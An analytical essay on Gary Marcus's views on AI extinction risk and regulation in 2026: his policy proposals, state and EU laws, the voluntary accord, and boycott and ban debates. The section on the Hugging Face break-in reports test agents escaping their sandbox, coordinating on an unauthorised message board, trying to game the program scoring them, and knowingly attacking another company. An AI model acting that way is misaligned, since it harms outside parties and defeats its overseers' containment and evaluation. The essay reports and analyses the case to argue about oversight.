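All this is difficult to dismiss as a diversion, since people don't usually resign from a company to help with its marketing. The writer Philip Ball still calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, but Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that at least some of the companies really believe it. He objects because he thinks a decade of warnings has made the companies richer, with investors who "toss in billions more" whenever somebody says that AI will kill us all. That may be true, but he doesn't offer any measurements, and it doesn't affect whether the warnings are correct. The warnings also don't always distract from other concerns. Hubinger's post prompted Marcus to call for a boycott of generative AI, largely over dangers that fall short of extinction.

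### The break-in at Hugging Face

By then there had been a real case of lost control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. Some of them escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's statement that an autonomous AI system had driven the attack "end to end".

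The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. Early reports, such as Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), said the agents were stealing the answers to the test. The investigation found that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task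 and went ahead anyway.

The agents had also misunderstood the test. They had already worked out how to produce answers the scorer would accept, but assumed that it would also check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in.

The agents at OpenAI give Marcus an excellent example of a system that is both powerful and reckless. In his boycott essay, he insists that the trouble with current machines is that they are too unreliable, not "too smart". But "unreliable" can mean failing at an assigned task, as the chatbot did when it couldn't get two people across a river, or succeeding at something nobody asked for, as the agents did. Greater ability tends to fix the first fault and can make the second much worse. METR found that the agents together achieved things none of them could have achieved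 alone. A less capable system would probably have given up without hurting anyone.

Experts disagree about how much ability the attack required. The security expert Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quotes, believes that a freely available model from 2025 could do the same in most networks if it had the right tools. He thinks the incident is surprising only if you assume that OpenAI's sandboxes were sound. Platformer draws the more worrying conclusion that efforts to align models are falling behind the models. Both explanations can be true, since either a better sandbox or better-aligned agents would have prevented the escape. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

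METR's account is limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. But the broad picture seems secure, and it supports part of each side's argument. The harm required competent agents, as those who fear highly capable AI would expect. It didn't require superintelligence or any wish to harm humanity, since the agents were only trying to pass a test. Hugging Face also had to clean up after another company's experiment, which is a clear negative externality.

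Marcus proposes going back to deterministic AI, which always gives the same output for the same input, unless somebody makes language models reliable. He points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. But a route planner isn't able to hack websites, which may explain its harmlessness better than determinism does. Determinism also wouldn't make an agent any safer if it broke out of its sandbox the same way every time.

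### Low odds of doom, high odds of dystopia

"My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," Marcus wrote on 9 September 2026. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. He thinks it is low because people are resilient, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. In his view, people would fight back if machines tried to take over, and there might be casualties but not annihilation. A day later he added that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need some way to kill everybody, and that he had never seen a convincing explanation of how it would do so.

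Marcus is much more worried about catastrophes that would not wipe out humanity, such as pathogens made with AI, wars started or escalated by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He sees no sign that any of this is under control, and thinks neither the companies nor the government has a serious plan. In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 5 October 2026), he predicts that AI will cause deaths.

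Marcus and Hubinger agree that there is no plan, but they disagree about the odds of extinction. Marcus points to human resilience, which is a reason to expect that somebody would survive. It does much less to answer Christiano's warning that "most people could die", because Marcus would be right about extinction even if only a few scattered people survived. His list of catastrophes is also in some tension with his insistence that the machines aren't too smart, because although disinformation only has to be convincing, an AI that helps somebody make a working pathogen has to get some difficult biology right.

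## What Marcus wants governments and the public to do

Marcus was asking for a regulator more than a year before his book came out. On 16 May 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened with a warning about what happens "when technology outpaces regulation," according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Both executives invited federal oversight but disagreed about whether it needed a new agency, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). Altman and Marcus both favoured one, and Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* took its headline from their agreement.

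Marcus's best-known intervention came during an exchange between Blumenthal and Altman. Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare and suggested that it might be unemployment, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. When Blumenthal pressed him, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world." Marcus replays the exchange in Aventine's *The Race to Control AI*.

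Four weeks later, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) answered the senators' written questions. He described a chatbot, available to millions of children, that had coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so she could go away with a 31-year-old man. He saw no way to guarantee that such systems were safe for teenagers and thought an age limit was worth considering. The replies also include early versions of most of the book's proposals.

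### Eleven proposals

According to the publisher's description, Marcus's book makes eight suggestions, but he told Hendrix he had come up with "11 or something like that." Eleven seems the better count. The suggestions in the description, the Hendrix interview and Marcus's discussion on Skeptic magazine's podcast include data rights, privacy, transparency, liability, testing before release, independent oversight, several layers of oversight, tax incentives, public research, an AI agency and international governance. Some of these overlap, so it would be easy to combine them into eight.

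Seven of them need telling apart:

- Testing before release would make a company show that a system's benefits outweigh its risks before large numbers of people can use it. It targets foreseeable harms, such as bad medical advice. A regulator would decide, with help from outside experts.
- Transparency about training data would make companies disclose what they trained on. It would mainly help artists and writers to get paid. Government inspectors could ask whether a system had trained on a particular picture, and the company would bear the cost of the inspection.
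- Independent oversight would continue after release. Scientists and auditors whom the company doesn't control would look for problems such as bias and misinformation, and the government would make the company cooperate.
- Liability comes in once somebody has suffered harm. Courts would make companies pay, even for indirect harm, as when criminals use their tools to commit cybercrime on a large scale. Marcus also wants licences and watermarks, marks that identify the system behind a text or picture, because victims need to know whom to sue.
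- Data rights would give people control over what companies do with their work and personal information. Marcus wants companies to train on copyrighted work only with permission. He also suggested that after about three years, systems that can't identify and pay their sources should lose access to such work. He asked for enforcement without saying who should do it.
- Tax incentives would reward companies for building socially useful AI, which the market may not reward enough. The tax authorities would have to decide what counts as useful, and that could be very hard.
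- Public research funding would pay for alternatives to large language models, much as the US government has sponsored research in medicine and aviation. It addresses the industry's concentration on one technology, and it needs a funder rather than an enforcer.

The last two make most sense if Marcus is right that another kind of AI, such as the neurosymbolic systems he favours, would be safer. The other five would be just as useful even if large language models turned out to be the best AI anyone can build.

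### An agency for AI

Hendrix read Marcus a line from his book that calls an AI agency "the single best thing that Congress could do." His main reason is that the Senate is far too slow to make a new law whenever GPT-5 gives way to GPT-6, a view he came away with after talking to Senator Dick Durbin at the hearing. Nobody expects senators to study the trial results for Wegovy, the weight-loss drug, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs people who understand medicine to do that. Marcus wants experts to do the same kind of work for AI.

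He calls the present arrangement "muddling through," with a few people in each of ten agencies paying a little attention to AI. He thought the Federal Trade Commission was doing an excellent job against fraud with the powers it had. But existing law has gaps. Defamation cases, for example, usually consider the speaker's intent, which a chatbot doesn't have.

Marcus was right that Congress is slow. As he complained in his boycott essay, it had still not voted on anything substantial by September 2026. But an agency might be slow too. Clinical trials often take years, and a company may replace a language model within months.

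The *Replies* describe an approval process in which a company that wants to release a system widely would submit a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Researchers who release something on a small scale would only have to register it. Alondra Nelson, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, made the same comparison with medicine on Marcus's podcast. She wanted AI companies to have to show that their products are safe, as drug companies do, and Marcus replied, "Amen."

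It seems right that the company should have to prove its product is safe, since it has the data and makes the money. The FDA's procedure is harder to copy. The agency approves a drug for particular conditions, and a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A general-purpose model has no single use to approve. The same model may help a student with an essay and a nurse with a dosage, and the skill that lets it find security flaws for a bank also lets it find them for a thief. A regulator can't weigh the benefits against the risks without guessing who will use the model and for what.

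The number of users makes this worse. If something never goes wrong in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. If testers hold a million conversations with a chatbot and none ends in disaster, the rate could still be as high as three in a million. If the public holds a billion conversations a day, that could mean up to 3,000 disasters daily. Even this assumes that the public will behave like the testers, which criminals certainly won't.

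Marcus suggested a structure that fits AI better, in which the agency might have separate directors for particular kinds of AI or particular dangers, such as cybercrime, market manipulation and disinformation. A regulator would then not need to list everything a model might do before testing whether it can help somebody attack a power station.

An approval required only for release would also have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test. That test might even have fallen under Marcus's light rules for small-scale research. In medicine, a company must go to the FDA before it tries a new drug on people, not just before it sells the drug. An AI agency would similarly need some authority over dangerous experiments.

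Senator Josh Hawley raised a different worry at the hearing, that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. In the exchange, reprinted in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus answered Hawley's other points but not this one. The worry is harder to dismiss now, because Marcus himself thinks the White House is too close to OpenAI, and a president would presumably appoint the new agency's head. Giving outside experts a right to see the evidence would help, provided they could also speak publicly.

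### Leaving it to the companies

Michael Rosen, who reviewed the book for the Washington Free Beacon, opposes the agency. He thinks industry associations can write independent, enforceable guidelines that would serve developers and users much better. Marcus answers in the book that "the fox can't guard the henhouse." Rosen also argues that the largest companies want regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. That is a danger with any expensive approval process. Marcus's exemption for small releases helps, but a small company would still face the full cost just as it began to compete with the largest ones.

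By autumn 2026 self-regulation was White House policy. In mid-September Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave assurances that companies would hold products back until they were safe. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, replied that OpenAI needed cash and had released GPT-6 Astra, a model that was harder to monitor than the previous one. He likened self-regulation to letting cigarette companies make their own safety decisions. The release shows that OpenAI accepted some loss of safety, but not that it did so for money.

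On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord resembles Rosen's proposal, but no industry association enforces it. It differs from Marcus's proposal because the auditor reports to the company's own board and the company can legally ignore the findings. *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026), a PBS News Hour Classroom lesson based on Marcus's television interview that evening, indicates that he wanted the United States to set up independent evaluators. A few days later he told Fox Business that self-policing left infrastructure vulnerable,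 as Moriarty reports.

Some former insiders agree with him. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) describes a hearing on 5 October at which people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke of a reckless culture. One of them, Jacob Coxon, said that fixing things later works for a photo-sharing app but not for technology this powerful. Current employees told the same hearing that their companies were intensely focused on safety. Neither group is a representative sample of staff, because the first resigned in protest and the second was sent by the companies.

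### Leaving it to the courts

In 2023, Hawley suggested letting anyone harmed by AI sue the company. Marcus replied that this would make a lot of lawyers wealthy but would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. He also said it was unclear which laws would apply if, for example, a foreign government produced billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley said the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself, and Marcus agreed that lawsuits should remain available.

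The argument came up again in September 2026, when the technology investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks promoted liability as an alternative to regulation. On 17 September Marcus called this a false dichotomy, writing that aviation has and needs both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, verification and investigation of incidents. According to Marcus, Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

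Marcus has the stronger argument here. Liability works well when victims know who hurt them and the company can afford to pay. Rejected job applicants often don't know who hurt them. And because a company can lose no more than it owns, the threat of damages does less to discourage it from taking a risk that could do a hundred times that much damage to society. Rules that apply before any harm occurs can deal with both cases, although they can't compensate anyone.

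### Who would benefit?

Jewell raises a more awkward objection, that rules like these would in practice further disempower ordinary people. A few companies and investors already hold the data and the money, and he says a fair system would give everybody the education to use code, real access to training data and a say in where it comes from. For example, if Marcus's copyright rule means every book needs a licence, rich companies can buy the licences but a small group of volunteers can't. The payments would go to copyright owners, and most people don't own the copyright in anything valuable.

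None of this counts against testing or auditing models, which could protect people who own nothing. Jewell was also writing when AI had hardly featured in a presidential campaign, and he thought the public didn't care. But by September 2026, a Politico poll cited by Marcus had found that nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, a danger Marcus considers unlikely.

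### The law in late 2026

When the book came out, Marcus told Hendrix that the European Union at least had some legislation, whereas Americans were "sitting ducks." American states have since begun to act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

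These laws mostly require companies to explain their plans and report accidents, which is a much weaker requirement than having to convince a regulator before release. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law covers.

The European Commission can do much more. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The AI Act also makes providers publish a summary of their training content. The Commission is the nearest thing to the agency Marcus wants, although companies don't need its approval before every release. The Next Web reported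 in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research prevents the Commission from overseeing internal testing, which would include experiments like OpenAI's.

The US federal framework is harder to assess because the government has kept it secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for voluntary arrangements with developers of "covered frontier models," as Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains. A federal testing centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But Forlini (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the framework's details. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish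 the framework so that Congress could use it to write legislation.

"Voluntary" may not be the right word, either. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. So the federal government can already keep a model off the market, as Marcus's agency could, but it does so without a public standard, and outsiders can't tell whether it decides well.

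Measured against these laws and agreements, Marcus's programme has made some progress, but no part of it is complete:

| Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Partly met: the US government tests some models, under terms it keeps secret |
| Transparency about training data | Partly met: the EU requires a summary |
| Independent oversight | Partly met: the EU has the powers, and audits begin in Illinois in 2028 |
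| Liability | Not met: the new fines punish companies but don't compensate victims |
| Data rights | Partly met: EU copyright owners can opt out of training, but Marcus wants companies to ask first |
| Tax incentives | Not met |
| Public research funding | Partly met: some existed in 2024, but industry spent vastly more |
| A dedicated agency | Not met in the US; partly met in the EU |

### Boycott, pause or ban

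Marcus already supported a boycott in 2024. In the book's epilogue he asked readers to avoid generative AI from companies that don't pay artists and writers or protect their copyright, and he told Hendrix that six months without customers would have an amazing effect. He said that if aeroplanes kept crashing, people would refuse to fly until somebody made them reliable, but he didn't expect enough people to join an AI boycott.

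But passengers avoid dangerous planes to save their own lives. Much of the harm from AI falls on people other than its users, as Marcus himself says, so users have less reason to give it up. In 2024 he could ask how many people really needed a chatbot, but users would give up more by forgoing the far more capable systems of 2026.

On 9 September 2026 Marcus again called for a boycott, this time over safety. He had lost faith in the government and described the boycott as a last resort. He also wanted companies to pause "building (or at least deploying)" what he calls incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people can't trust or align with human values, and to stop giving it internet access. A pause on deployment alone would still let companies build and test such systems, and a test had gone wrong at OpenAI.

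He expected people to object that China would carry on regardless, and he proposed making a deal with China. He also quoted the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked whether anyone is really sure that China would build something it couldn't control. It's a good question, but a deal would still need a way for each country to check on the other.

Marcus opposes a permanent ban. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause AI development in the United States and ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, with prison sentences of 20 years, according to a summary that Marcus quotes. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) said that a pause might be necessary, perhaps even for several years. But he thought the ban was too broad, would leave the US behind and gave too little weight to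 present harms. He also considered it naive about how hard it is to measure whether a system has reached human level.

He preferred wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which would let companies go on developing narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier. They could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that people could control them. For the most powerful systems, this might amount to a ban for now, since Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Congress would have to change the law to end the restriction in Sanders and Casar's bill, whereas under Aguirre's wording a company could present its evidence to the independent authority. The United States would first have to create that authority.
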